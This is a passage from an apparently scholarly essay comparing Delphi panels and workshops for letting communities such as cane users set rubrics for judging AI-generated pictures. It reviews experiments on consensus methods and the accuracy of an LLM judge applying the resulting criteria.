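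Linstone and Turoff concede that Delphi removes tone of voice, gestures and looks, and that these are often a vital part of communication. When a workshop participant sighs and says "I suppose that one's all right", the facilitator learns something that a rating of 6 wouldn't show. The facilitator's chance to ask about the sigh is probably the best argument for expecting more depth from a workshop.

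People in a meeting can also build on each other's remarks. One person's complaint about the cane in an AI picture may prompt another to say that blind people in these pictures are always alone, and within a minute the group is discussing how pictures portray blind people. A Delphi panel could have the same exchange, but each reply might take a round. An anonymous discussion board makes this faster, if people come back to read the replies. But a group that has spent ten minutes talking about loneliness may never get to details such as the tip of the cane.

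### Learning from other people's reasons, or giving in to their numbers

In the UK, red bands on a white cane mean that its user is deaf as well as blind. Suppose two panellists who don't know this both give a rating of 8 to a picture of a cane with red tape. Before the next round, one reads a comment that explains the red bands and lowers her rating to 3. The other skips the comments, sees that the median is 3, and lowers his rating to match. The organisers record two identical changes, even though the first panellist learned something and would probably give the same answer next month, while the second reported what other people think.

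The optimistic account of Delphi assumes that panellists mostly change their answers because they have learned something from one another. Resource Papers in Action Research explains that a panellist who believes her answer was right has a motive to produce information that the others lack, so the panel's later judgments rest on more complete information. Sackman called this kind of agreement authentic, but he thought that Delphi mostly produced specious agreement, because a panellist who sees the median has in effect seen the "correct" answer. He pointed out that, according to Dalkey, panels converged as well when they saw only the median as when they also saw reasons.

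Sackman compared Delphi to an experiment that Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to move. People who judged the distance alone gave very different answers. When they then heard each other's estimates in groups of two or three, their answers converged on a shared but wrong figure within about three sessions, roughly as many as a Delphi panel has rounds.

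The comparison with Sherif's experiment is fair only for some items. His subjects sat in a dark room with nothing to go on except each other's answers. Someone blind from birth who has to rate the contrast between a cane and its background is in much the same position. But a person who uses a cane every day has good grounds for judging whether the tip should be at the bottom, and ought to be harder to sway. Organisers should therefore be most suspicious of convergence on items that panellists had little to say about in the first place.

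Reasons can mislead people too. Sackman cites a study from the 1930s in which Douglas McGregor asked 246 people to predict the membership of the US Communist Party. When they had no information, the middle half of their estimates ran from 100,000 to a million. McGregor then gave them past membership figures that were five times too high, and 76% of the new predictions fell between 150,000 and 200,000. The true figure for the year before was about 35,000. These people behaved sensibly and still agreed on a wrong number. A confident but false comment about what red bands mean could mislead a panel of cane users in the same way, whereas in a meeting someone might contradict it on the spot.

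The difference matters because a rating that someone changed to fit in adds no evidence about what the community wants. If five of 30 panellists simply copy the median, the final round records the opinions of only 25 people. Organisers can ask everyone who changes a rating to say why, show the comments before the numbers, and publish the first-round ratings beside the final ones. People also conform in workshops, and do so in front of each other, so conformity is not a reason to prefer workshops. Experimenters have tried to measure how much of the change in Delphi ratings comes from each source.

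Panellists may also change their ratings to give way to people with more at stake. For example, a panellist with useful sight may raise her rating for written descriptions of pictures from 5 to 8 because she sees that people with no sight want them badly. She hasn't learned anything new about pictures and isn't following the majority. Her reason seems a good one, but she can only act on it if the feedback shows each group's ratings separately.

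### Sackman's critique and the replies to it

Sackman reviewed about 150 Delphi studies for his 1974 report, which became the book *Delphi Critique* in 1975. He criticised their vague questions, snap answers and pressure to conform, and he also objected that nobody is accountable for the result. Each panellist can blame the other anonymous members, the director can claim only to have reported the group's opinion, and the client can deny any involvement. The same objection applies to AI, since a developer could say that the community chose the rubric, and outsiders could not find a panel member to ask.

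He also thought that Delphi discourages argument. Organisers often ask only the people with unusual ratings to justify them, so those in the middle never have to defend theirs. They can easily fix this by asking everyone for reasons, though this makes the questionnaire longer.

In a 1975 reply, Peter Goldschmidt agreed that researchers had run many Delphi projects badly but held that bad applications don't discredit a technique. Sackman's own wording is consistent with this reply. He wrote that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results are unreliable, and he had not compared the method systematically with its competitors.

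Some of Sackman's complaints were already in circulation, and Linstone and Turoff answer them in their introduction without naming him. They call it a "virtual" problem that someone has to choose the panel, because someone has to choose the members of a committee too. They say the same of the organisers' honesty, and add that misrepresentation is more likely to come to light in a Delphi summary than in an ordinary report by a study group. This is only partly convincing, because a panellist can notice that her own comment is missing from the summary but, unlike a workshop participant, she hasn't heard what the others said and can't tell how their comments were treated.

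Sackman's main charge against Delphi was that it passes off attitudes as predictions. This charge does not apply when an evaluator is asking about attitudes, such as how cane users feel about a picture. Sackman accepted studies of people's opinions as long as the researchers were explicit about whom they had sampled. His objections to vague items, hidden conformity and hand-picked panels still apply, but they do not support a general case for workshops. He thought either format could be shown to be better only for a particular task.

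Researchers mostly ignored Sackman's advice to drop Delphi. Khodyakov and his team found about 20,000 articles that use or discuss it, roughly a third of them from the first two and a half years of the 2020s. RAND, which published Sackman's critique, now offers guidance in which Khodyakov and colleagues describe Delphi as a gold-standard approach, above all in medicine. The method's popularity does not refute the critique, because Sackman had already attributed it to convenience and low cost.

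### Three ways for a result to be legitimate

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which a government has when its decisions reflect what people want, from output legitimacy, which it has when those decisions solve people's problems. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the quality of the process in between, such as whether it is open and whether anyone is accountable for it. For a rubric, these become questions about who took part, how fairly the process ran, and whether anyone used the result and found that it worked.

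A Delphi panel of 200 cane users from all over a country would do well on representation, but it could still do badly on fairness if the organisers merged the comments in private and nobody could check how. In a workshop with eight people from one city, few people would have a say, but each of them could watch the facilitator write down the criteria and object to the wording. Other organisers could just as easily reverse the result on fairness, if a Delphi team published every comment and merger and a facilitator wrote up the workshop notes alone afterwards.

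A large panel doesn't make up for an unfair process. If people learned that the organisers had quietly reworded the items their client disliked, the 200 panellists would do little to help defend the rubric and might be the first to attack it.

The format has very little effect on how the findings are used or what results from them. A developer can ignore a Delphi report as easily as workshop notes. Delphi may have a small advantage because it ends with a list of items and percentages that an engineer can turn into a rubric. A workshop may produce better explanations of the criteria. Either way, the evaluator has to test the rubric on new pictures.

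### Being consulted is not the same as deciding

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation for the US government, described participation as a ladder with eight rungs. On the lowest two (manipulation and therapy), officials only pretend to involve people. She called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism because people may speak but can't make sure anyone acts on what they say. People have real power over the decision only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

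Most Delphi panels and workshops are consultation, because the organisers choose the question and decide what to do with the answers. In the cane workshops run by Johnson and colleagues, the researchers made the final decisions about the rubric. A Delphi panel would also have been consultation if its organisers had kept the same decisions.

A project moves up the ladder through a commitment about who decides. Machielsen and colleagues gave patients the final say over which outcomes to keep, and could have done so with or without a questionnaire. An AI developer could promise in advance to use every criterion the panel accepts, or give a group of cane users a veto over the finished rubric.

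Mushkani and colleagues propose vetoes of this kind. Participants in their workshops consistently argued that decisions should lie with the communities that have to live with an AI system. The 20 participants were nine researchers, six people from industry and five civil-society advocates, so this is mostly a view professionals hold about communities. It would be worth asking the communities how much of the work they want. Some people may prefer to spend twenty minutes on a questionnaire and leave the rest to an organisation they trust. Arnstein's ladder puts control at the top, which makes that choice look like a lower form of participation than it needs to be.

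### A Delphi that looks for disagreement

A developer who wants a short rubric has an obvious reason to seek consensus. A community has less reason to, since the items everyone agrees on may be the ones developers could have guessed, such as the tip at the bottom of the cane. Turoff introduced the policy Delphi in 1969 to bring out the strongest opposing views on questions for which, in his view, there are no experts, "only informed advocates and referees". He didn't want the panel to make the decision, and he expected a small committee to meet afterwards and use the results.

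The organisers first decide how to state the issue and which options exist. They then collect everyone's initial position, ask for the reasons behind the disagreements, have the panel evaluate those reasons, and put the options to the panel again. Turoff thought this would take five rounds in principle, though most organisers manage with three or four by preparing the obvious options themselves. Panellists rate how desirable and feasible each option is. They also rate how important each argument is and how confident they are that it is valid. They may answer "no judgment", but the scales have no neutral point, because Turoff wanted people to think until they took a side.

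Separate ratings for importance and validity help show what a disagreement is about. If cane users disagree about whether red tape signals deafness, the organisers can look it up and tell them. If they all accept that it does, but some still want the tape in the picture because their own cane has it, more information won't resolve the disagreement. Turoff considered it essential to distinguish people who lack information from people whose interests differ if a policy Delphi is to find out which options are acceptable.

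To find the items that divide a panel most, he recommended a measure that Jerry Schneider had proposed. The organisers take the average rating m of each subgroup and add up the differences between all pairs of subgroups:

P = Σ |m_g − m_h|, over every pair of subgroups g and h.

Suppose blind, partially sighted and deafblind panellists give red tape average ratings of 3, 4 and 9. The differences between each pair of averages add up to P = 1 + 6 + 5 = 12. If their averages for white sections are 9, 8 and 9, then P = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the organisers know to discuss red tape. The measure misses disagreement within a subgroup, because a group split evenly between 1 and 9 has the same average as one in which everybody says 5.

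Policy Delphi answers part of Sackman's critique. Sackman wanted organisers to reward dissenters and map the controversy, and he cited Turoff among those who had already complained that Delphi suppresses argument. Linstone and Turoff named unexplored disagreement as a common reason Delphi studies fail, because discouraged dissenters drop out. Policy Delphi also takes a lot of work. Turoff warned that the second questionnaire may contain five to ten times as much material as the first.

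*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 policy Delphi on the future of AI governance in Europe. The researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Of the 29 people who took part, only 12 answered both rounds, because the researchers admitted newcomers to the second to get a wider range of views. For the same reason, and because the first round had produced so much text, they sent back only general findings and asked new questions instead of repeating the old ones. Panellists couldn't reconsider their ratings in light of other people's reasons, so the study was closer to two linked surveys than to the process Turoff described, and it can't show whether panellists learned from each other or conformed.

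Ojanen and colleagues found more consensus, or at least neutrality, than they had expected, partly because of how they counted it. They used five-point scales with a neutral middle, added together the most popular pair of neighbouring answers, and called a total of 80% or more a high level of consensus. One item stated that safety concerns would lead to severe restrictions on ever larger AI models within a few years. Forty-one per cent thought this unlikely and another 41% chose the neutral answer, which the researchers recorded as high consensus. Half of these people had not taken a side. On Turoff's scales, they would have had to choose one or admit that they had no judgment.

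The written comments showed disagreements that did not appear in the ratings. Experts who gave similar ratings for the risks of AI were worried about different things, some about harm to society in the near future and others about long-term threats to human existence. Several described citizen participation as important in their comments, yet it came last when the panel had to rank priorities. One explained that setting up institutions that citizens' views could feed into mattered even more. An evaluator who had only the ranking might have concluded that these experts cared little about what citizens think.

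The choice of panel also limits the results. In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself, but only one of the 19 respondents came from industry. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have skewed the results. A method meant to bring out opposing views needs panelists who hold them, so a panel on pictures of canes would need people who like the red tape as well as people who can't stand it.

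## Experiments on Delphi panels and comparisons with meetings

Most of the experiments about preferences come from medicine, where researchers use Delphi panels to draw up **core outcome sets**. A core outcome set is a short list of results, such as pain or survival, that every clinical trial for a condition should measure. Patients and professionals usually rate the candidates from 1 to 9. These lists can't be correct or incorrect, so the task is closer to choosing criteria for judging a picture of a cane than to forecasting. Experimenters can randomly assign panellists different feedback and test whether the lists differ, but they can't tell which list is better.

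### Seeing one group's ratings or both

In *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback* (2016), Brookes, Macefield and colleagues ran the same experiment inside three surveys. One was about which outcomes to measure after colorectal cancer surgery, another was about which to measure after breast reconstruction, and the third was about what surgeons should tell patients before oesophageal cancer surgery. After the first round, half of the panellists saw only the ratings from their own group (patients or professionals), while the other half saw both groups' ratings side by side. About 675 people completed the second round.

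The extra information didn't make people change their minds more often. In both arms, most groups changed about half of their ratings, and the average change was between 0.8 and 1.7 points. But the arms differed in which items passed the 70/15 rule. The table gives the number of items that one group accepted and the other did not.

| Survey | Panellists saw their own group's ratings | Panellists saw both groups' ratings |
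|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancer surgery | 16 of 46 | 12 of 46 |
| Breast reconstruction | 6 of 34 | 2 of 34 |
| Oesophageal cancer surgery | 10 of 29 | 11 of 51 |

Agreement between patients and professionals rose by 9, 12 and 13 percentage points, and Brookes and colleagues recommend showing everyone each group's ratings separately. The oesophageal figure is hard to interpret because the two arms rated different lists. The 51 items include 22 that only one group had kept after the first round, and both groups may have dropped many of these under the second round's stricter rule. It is fairer to compare the 29 items that everyone rated, where the average gap between patients and professionals was 0.40 points when people saw only their own group's ratings and 0.23 when they saw both groups' ratings. So the effect is probably real, but it is less than a fifth of a point on a nine-point scale.

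In the colorectal survey, all of the additional agreement was about which outcomes to leave out. Patients and professionals both accepted ten outcomes in each arm, but the number they both rejected rose from 20 in one arm to 24 in the other. The breast reconstruction survey was similar, with one more joint acceptance and three more joint rejections. An evaluator who wants to protect a minority's criteria should be wary of this kind of agreement.

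The colorectal survey shows how a group might lose an outcome it wanted. In the first round, patients rated passing blood 7 on average, and professionals rated it 5. In the second round, 79% of the patients who had seen only patients' ratings called it essential, compared with 55% of those who had also seen the professionals'. With a threshold of 70%, only patients in the first arm would have kept it. Deference to professionals could explain this gap, but not the one for the number of lymph nodes removed. Professionals rated that outcome more highly than patients did, yet 56% of the patients who saw the professionals' ratings called it essential, compared with 74% of those who didn't. With just over 40 patients in each arm and 46 outcomes, a few gaps of this size will arise by chance.

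*A randomised trial comparing three Delphi feedback strategies* (MacLennan, Kirkham and colleagues, 2018) added a third arm with pooled feedback, in which panellists saw a single summary of everyone's ratings. The panel's 118 patients and 56 professionals rated 79 outcomes for prostate cancer. After the second round, patients and professionals agreed on 92% of outcomes with own-group feedback and 90% with separate feedback from both groups. For pooled feedback, the figure is 84% in the abstract and 87% in the results. MacLennan and colleagues found no meaningful difference, but agreement had already been between 84% and 91% in the first round, which left little room for one. Each arm also had only about 15 professionals, so one of them could move the group's percentage by almost seven points.

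Pooled feedback should worry evaluators most. *The COMET Handbook* (2017), a guide to developing core outcome sets, warns that it hides differences between groups. It would hide the invented cane panel's split over written descriptions, for example. Brookes and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which physicians and managers made different choices depending on whether they saw their own group's ratings or the whole panel's. None of these researchers compared pooled with separate feedback on a panel that was already badly divided.

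Another trial might have helped, but no results appear to have been published. According to its registry entry, *Protocol Lab for Online Trials-Delphi* enrolled 385 people and ended in October 2019. The organisers planned to show the groups' views together, one group's alone, or one after the other (Syfrah, 2018).

### The reasons people give for changing a rating

Experimenters can also ask panellists why they changed a rating. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, collected 2,298 reasons from three surveys, on anal, stomach and prostate cancer. In the first two, a box for giving a reason appeared whenever someone moved a rating across a boundary, for example from "important" to "critically important". In the prostate survey, which MacLennan and colleagues had used for their trial, people got one box at the end.

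Time to reflect was the most common reason the researchers could classify, at 23%. The second, at 21%, was what they call vicarious thinking, which means trying to see an outcome from someone else's point of view. About two thirds of the comments about vicarious thinking mentioned other people's scores.

A comment like "other people's scores influenced me" could come from someone who had learned something or had simply given in. The details favour a more generous reading for at least some of the professionals. Across the three surveys, vicarious thinking made up about 26% of professionals' reasons and 9% of patients'. Panellists mentioned being influenced by patients' ratings in 103 comments, and by professionals' ratings alone in only 16. Patients were a minority on the anal and stomach cancer panels, so a doctor who moved towards them there was deferring to the people who have to live with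 the outcome, not following the majority. A panellist with useful sight might similarly defer to those without it about written descriptions. But half of the comments about other people's scores don't say whose scores they were, and people may prefer to report a reason that sounds considerate.

About a fifth of the patients' reasons for changing their answers concerned their own experience rather than the panel, for instance that their health had improved or they had had more treatment since the first round. The rounds were four to 19 weeks apart. Cane users' opinions of AI pictures may change less in that time, but someone who sees a bad picture between rounds could well answer differently.

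In all three surveys, the number of outcomes that reached consensus rose between the first and second rounds, from 12 to 14 for anal cancer, from 11 to 13 for stomach cancer and from 9 to 13 for prostate cancer. Fish and colleagues conclude that a Delphi survey is better than a single questionnaire for building consensus. The numbers don't show how much the feedback contributed, because no group rated the outcomes twice without seeing feedback. How often panellists cited "time to reflect" suggests that such a group would have changed some ratings too. In addition, 9% to 31% of panellists left between rounds, which can produce consensus by itself.

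The same data give a rough idea of how much explanation organisers can expect from a comment box. I have put together the figures for people who changed a rating enough to be asked for an explanation.

| Survey | Patients who gave a reason | Professionals who gave a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anal cancer | 28 of 46 (61%) | 43 of 86 (50%) |
| Stomach cancer | 74 of 129 (57%) | 117 of 365 (32%) |
| Prostate cancer | 86 of 102 (84%) | 24 of 44 (55%) |

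Patients explained themselves more often than professionals in every survey, which is encouraging for panels of people with lived experience. Still, about two in five patients in the first two surveys never wrote anything, even though the box for explanations appeared when they changed their rating.

### Missed rounds and panels without rounds

Organisers have to decide whether to keep inviting people who miss a round. *Two different invitation approaches for consecutive rounds of a Delphi survey* (Boel, Navarro-Compán and colleagues, 2021) tested two policies in a three-round survey on axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The researchers randomly divided 188 patients and 188 experts into two arms. In the first arm, they invited only people who had answered the previous round, while in the second they invited everyone to every round. In the final round, 46% of the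 first arm and 61% of the second responded.

The two arms reached the same decision on 11 of 12 candidate outcomes. The exception was symptoms outside the muscles and skeleton, which passed only in the arm that invited everyone (73% against 61%). Boel and colleagues conclude that the policy doesn't affect the result and that organisers may as well invite everyone. This seems right for a panel that broadly agrees. But inviting everyone meant that people who first joined in the second or third round saw the group's scores before giving any ratings. Organisers of a cane panel could avoid this by asking latecomers to fill in the first questionnaire before they see any feedback.

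A real-time Delphi has no rounds. Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, compared it with a three-round Delphi on the treatment of neonatal encephalopathy, a disorder of brain function in newborn babies. They randomly assigned 222 parents, health professionals and researchers to the two formats, 111 to each. In the real-time version, panellists rated an outcome, immediately saw charts of how each group had rated it, and could change their answer before moving to the next.

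Of the real-time panellists, 83% finished. Of the others, 85% completed the first round but only 54% completed all three, so the organisers lost people each time they asked them to come back, not because of the questionnaire itself. The same probably applies to panels on AI outputs, and the losses could well be worse, because a cane user has less at stake in a picture than a parent has in the treatment of a sick baby.

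Quirke and colleagues emphasise that the two panels classified 73% of the 92 outcomes in the same way. But the real-time panel was more favourable on 23 of the other 25, and it accepted 65 outcomes in total, compared with 50 for the panel with rounds. The format may have caused this, or the real-time panel may have included a few raters who were more generous, which would have raised the ratings of many outcomes at once. The study had only one panel per format, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right. The difference would be large for a rubric, because a developer would get 15 more requirements from the real-time panel.

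Neither panel converged much. The standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread, fell from 2.17 to 2.08 in the panel with rounds and from 1.92 to 1.87 in the real-time panel. Real-time panellists left more than 85% of their ratings unchanged, and across all ratings they moved slightly less than the panellists with rounds. Quirke and colleagues suggest that convergence may be better in real time because the people who changed a rating there changed it a lot, but this compares only the changed ratings in the real-time panel with all the ratings in the panel with rounds.

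The order in which people joined also seems to have affected how far they moved their ratings. In the researchers' model, when real-time panellists changed a rating, the first recruit moved 78% of the way to the group's final average and the last recruit moved all the way. If a charity supplied the first 20 members of a real-time cane panel, everyone else would see their ratings first. Organisers could recruit the first members from several places, or hide the charts until enough people from each group have answered.

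### Rating criteria or putting them in order

A developer may also want to know which criteria matter most. Del Grande and Kaczorowski (2023), in *Rating versus ranking in a Delphi survey*, tested whether the way panellists are asked changes their answers. Their panel of 20 patients and 16 clinicians in Quebec suggested 41 priorities for organising heart care in general practice. Half of the panel then rated the priorities from 1 to 7, and the other half ranked them.

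Both halves ranked the same six priorities highest, in slightly different orders. Each half's seventh priority was missing from the other's final shortlist, and the two shortlists of 16 items had only 11 in common. Del Grande and Kaczorowski report moderately high agreement on the order, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than would be expected by chance. That figure covers only the 11 shared items, so it leaves out the clearest disagreements.

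Some of the difference may come from how the researchers made the shortlists. People in the ranking half ordered the items within each theme, and an item was shortlisted if at least two thirds of them put it in the top half of its theme. A good item in a strong theme could be dropped while a weaker item in a poor theme was kept. The rating half avoided this problem because people could give high marks to every item in a theme.

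Panellists found ranking clearly harder. Five of the 18 people in the ranking half dropped out, compared with one in the other half, though a difference that small could be due to chance. For a cane rubric, rating looks like the better choice unless the evaluator needs an order of priority, and even then only the first few places in the ranking deserve much trust.

### Whether a second panel would give the same answer

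One of Dalkey's checks on value judgments was whether two similar groups reach similar results. A RAND team tried this check with online panels of professionals in *Conducting Online Expert panels* (2011). The team asked the panels which features define "continuous quality improvement", a term that healthcare researchers use in many different ways. This question, like the choice of criteria for a rubric, has no answer that can be looked up.

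The team randomly divided 119 researchers and practitioners into two panels of about 20 and two of about 40. Using ExpertLens, each panel spent a week rating 11 features, a week discussing the ratings on an anonymous, unmoderated message board, and a week rating the features again. A feature counted as important if more than two thirds of a panel rated it 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

Ratings within the panels moved closer together after the discussion. Their average distance from the panel's median fell in 36 of 43 cases. But the panels agreed less with each other. Before the discussion, all four gave the same verdict on seven of the 11 features, accepting four and rejecting three. Afterwards, they gave the same verdict on only five.

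Two features are not many, and a verdict can flip when one or two people change a rating. But this is what one would expect if the members of each panel had partly persuaded one another of their panel's view. A panel that feels increasingly sure of its answer may be moving away from what another panel of the same people would have said. In the study by Boel and colleagues, by contrast, the two arms answered an identical questionnaire before any feedback, and their average ratings differed by at most half a point on a nine-point scale. Those arms were larger, with 122 and 110 respondents, and averages are steadier than verdicts, so the lack of feedback is only one possible reason why the arms agreed more closely.

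The RAND team summarised the agreement between its panels with kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by luck. In its simplest form, for two panels,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two panels each accept seven of 11 features and agree on nine. By chance they would agree on (7/11)² + (4/11)², or about 54%. Their actual agreement is 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.61. The RAND team used a version for four panels that gives partial credit for near misses, and got 0.36. By convention this counts as "fair" agreement, which was the level the team had set in advance as acceptable. For a rubric that decides whether an AI model passes a test, it's rather low.

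An evaluator can take advantage of this by running several small panels instead of one large one. Criteria that all the panels accept can go straight into the rubric, while those that only some accept need more discussion. The RAND team proposed further discussion of the five features that three of its four panels had endorsed.

Of the participants who had answered the study's first questionnaire, 62% posted on its message board. The most active panel produced 89 comments in a week, or about eight per feature. On a seven-point scale, participants felt fairly comfortable expressing their views (5.5 on average), but they were close to neutral on whether the discussion had led them to revise their answers (4.2). Members of the smaller panels were less inclined to say that people had debated each other's views (3.6 on average, compared with 4.7 in the larger panels). So a panel of eight or ten,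 a good size for a workshop, may be too small for a lively discussion online. All the participants were professionals who had volunteered to improve the vocabulary of their own field. Practitioners found the system harder to use than researchers did, and members of the public might find it harder still.

### Delphi panels against meetings

None of the trials described so far included a group that met. The experiments that did mostly used questions with a correct answer. Gene Rowe and George Wright counted their results in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting* (2001). Delphi groups gave more accurate answers than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate ones in one, with two ties. Compared with a simple average of people's separate answers, Delphi did better in twelve studies and worse in two, with two ties. These counts don't show how large the differences were.

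In 2011, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong compared four methods, including Delphi and face-to-face meetings. They divided 227 people among the methods, with 11 groups for each, and asked ten factual questions that called for percentage estimates. They found no significant difference in accuracy overall. Delphi was more accurate than the meetings on two questions and equally accurate on the other eight.

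The task gave the meetings little chance to help, because nobody in the group had information that the others lacked. Cane users often have such information. For example, one panellist may know that red bands signal deafness, and another may know how a cane behaves on cobbles. Conversation could therefore help them more than it helped people guessing percentages, although a Delphi panel with a good comment box could pass on the same information.

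The participants' opinions of the methods may apply better to community judgments of AI outputs than the accuracy results do. Participants rated communicating in person more favourably than communicating through a computer, and found the meetings cooperative and effective. This somewhat supports Johnson and colleagues' view that live sessions foster buy-in, and it counts against Dalkey's impression that groups accept Delphi results more readily. But Graefe and Armstrong did not test whether people who enjoyed a meeting would still stand by its result a year later.

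### What a test with cane users would need

The medical trials are the closest evidence on preferences, but they differ from the evaluation of AI outputs. Panellists rated written descriptions of outcomes, many of which they had lived through. None of them looked at a picture or read a chatbot's answer and said what was wrong with it. People may accept the criterion "the cane has white sections" on a questionnaire and then reject half of the pictures that meet it. The trials also measured disagreement between patients and professionals, whereas the important differences here are among cane users themselves, whom an organiser might not think to separate into groups.

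A direct comparison would randomly assign cane users to Delphi panels or workshops and ask both to produce a rubric for the same kind of picture. Other cane users, who had taken part in neither, would then judge a new set of pictures, with detailed descriptions for those who can't see them. The better rubric would be the one whose verdicts matched theirs more often. To compare depth, researchers could test which format's recorded reasons better help an outsider predict verdicts on pictures that no criterion covers. To compare legitimacy, they could tell the other cane users how each rubric was made and ask whether they accept it.

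The comparison would need several groups in each format. RAND's four panels used the same method and still disagreed on six of 11 features, so a difference between one Delphi panel and one workshop would be very weak evidence about the formats. If the two formats were equally good, a single workshop's rubric would still beat a single Delphi panel's half the time by chance. With three groups in each format, all the workshop rubrics would beat all the Delphi rubrics by chance one time in 20, and with four in each, one time in 70. Four groups of ten in each format would require 80 cane users, plus the people who judge the pictures. A national charity might be able to recruit that many, but a small community might not have enough members.

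## Workshops where communities set the criteria

Most of the blind and partially sighted people whom Johnson and colleagues consulted had no chance to talk to one another. In the UK, each joined a video call with a facilitator and a companion of their choice, usually a sighted friend or relative, so that they could discuss the pictures with someone they already trusted. Only one participant brought a friend who also had sight loss. In India, groups of four or five people discussed the pictures together. The researchers call both kinds of session workshops.

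Ten people with sight loss in the UK, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala took part between December 2024 and April 2025. The UK participants judged pictures of guide canes and braille notetakers, electronic devices for reading and writing braille. The objects for Tamil Nadu were the pallanguzhi, a board game with rows of pits, and the mridangam, a drum with a head at each end. The objects for Kerala were the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat. Members of the research team from these communities helped to choose the objects. The sessions lasted an hour according to the paper's main text, but 45 to 90 minutes in the UK and two hours in India according to its appendix.

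The numbers for each object are small. Seven of the nine UK sessions covered the cane, and each Indian object had a single group.

### From a picture to a yes-or-no criterion

The facilitator of the UK sessions began by asking participants to imagine a media company that had collected pictures of a guide cane for people to use in slides, and needed to know which ones it should never show. The facilitator then read out a description of each picture. One cane was made of deep brown wood, with a curved grip, a straight body and a rubber tip. Participants were asked whether the company should show it and, if not, why not, and whether it was incorrect or offensive. After the last picture, they listed the features that mattered most, and the facilitator asked which of these could vary and which were more important than others.

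Participants often pointed out that a cane in a picture looked like a walking stick. When the facilitator asked them to elaborate, they explained that walking sticks are mostly for sighted people, and that they were disappointed when a picture missed what is particular to blind people's belongings. The researchers later recorded the visible features in such statements, such as the wood and the curved handle, as possible criteria, and the explanations as justifications. They drew two themes from the justifications: a blind person must be able to use the cane, and nobody should confuse it with an object that belongs mainly to sighted people. They put "No curved handles" under the first theme and "No wooden walking sticks" under the second.

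The facilitator's descriptions probably influenced the result. A blind member of the team had written a template so that every description of a cane covered its shape, material and colour. This treated all the pictures alike, but nearly every criterion in the finished rubric is also about those features. Participants were free to bring up other things, and their companions could see the picture, but it is easier to object to a feature that someone has just read out. The organisers of a Delphi panel have similar influence when they write the items.

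In the Indian groups, by contrast, participants first rated each picture individually, in the chat or aloud, and then discussed their ratings. The facilitator encouraged people who disagreed to understand each other's reasons but did not require consensus. Participants in the RAND/UCLA method also rate before they discuss, but in the Indian groups everyone could see who had given which rating.

### How closely the rubrics matched people's judgments

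To check the rubrics, the researchers applied them by hand to the workshop pictures. For more than 80% of the pictures, the results matched what most participants had said. This is a weak test, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, because they had used the same judgments to write the rubrics.

The evidence for the rubrics is weaker still because participants rejected most of the pictures. The rubrics matched the majority's judgment on about 85% of the 84 pictures, but rejecting every picture would have matched it on about 71%. The rubric for the mridangam rejected all 16 pictures of the drum and still scored 88%, because participants had accepted only two.

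Participants also disagreed with each other about 33% of the pictures, from 13% for the racing boat to 63% for the board game. In a group of four, one dissenter is enough to make a picture contested. The researchers counted ties as rejections. Indian participants could also answer "needs improvement", which the researchers counted as acceptance. Both choices are reasonable, but the opposite choice in either case would have changed the majority's verdict on some pictures.

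The researchers then tested whether a model could apply the rubrics to new pictures. They generated 50 pictures of each object with five image models. For each object, the person who had run the workshops and written the rubric labelled the pictures by hand, and GPT-4o, the LLM judge, labelled them too. The judge agreed with the human labels on 78% to 88% of the pictures. The last column of the table gives the agreement a judge would have reached by rejecting every picture.

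| Object | Pictures that passed by hand | Agreement of the LLM judge | Agreement from rejecting every picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 83% | 100% |

The guide cane was the only case where the judge did better than rejecting every picture would have, so an agreement of 80% or more means little when nearly all the pictures are bad. The person labelling by hand accepted none of the 50 boats, while the judge passed about one in six. A judge that rejected everything would still be useless, because it could never recognise an improvement.

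The judge did well on some criteria and badly on others. It agreed with the human labels 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections, but it caught only about one in nine of the deformed canes. It found properly arranged braille in 66% of the notetaker pictures, whereas the person labelling by hand found it in 10%. That criterion would matter a great deal to braille readers, who can't read dots in the wrong arrangement. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the researchers didn't try to tune it, so these figures are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. Some criteria would be difficult for any judge. Participants wanted the pallanguzhi board to be teak and the drum heads to be animal skin, and a photograph may not show either.

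The list of failures may be the most useful result for developers, because a single score for "cultural appropriateness" would not show them what to fix. When a GPT Image-1 picture of a notetaker failed, the reason was always invalid braille. Pictures from another model, Flux.1 Dev, failed on many criteria, and some had no braille or no keyboard.

### What the facilitator knew and the rubric left out

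A second researcher, who had not taken part in the workshops, applied the same rubrics by hand. On guide canes, this researcher and the facilitator gave the same final label to only 64% of the pictures. The second researcher had read "the body must have sections that are a white color" as requiring at least two white sections, but the facilitator meant that one was enough. They also disagreed about when a pattern becomes too decorative. The criterion that a Kasavu saree must not have "heavy embellishments" caused a similar problem. The facilitator knew that the participants were happy with a decorated border and objected only to extra decoration on the body of the saree. The second researcher, who had not heard this, failed sarees with any decoration.

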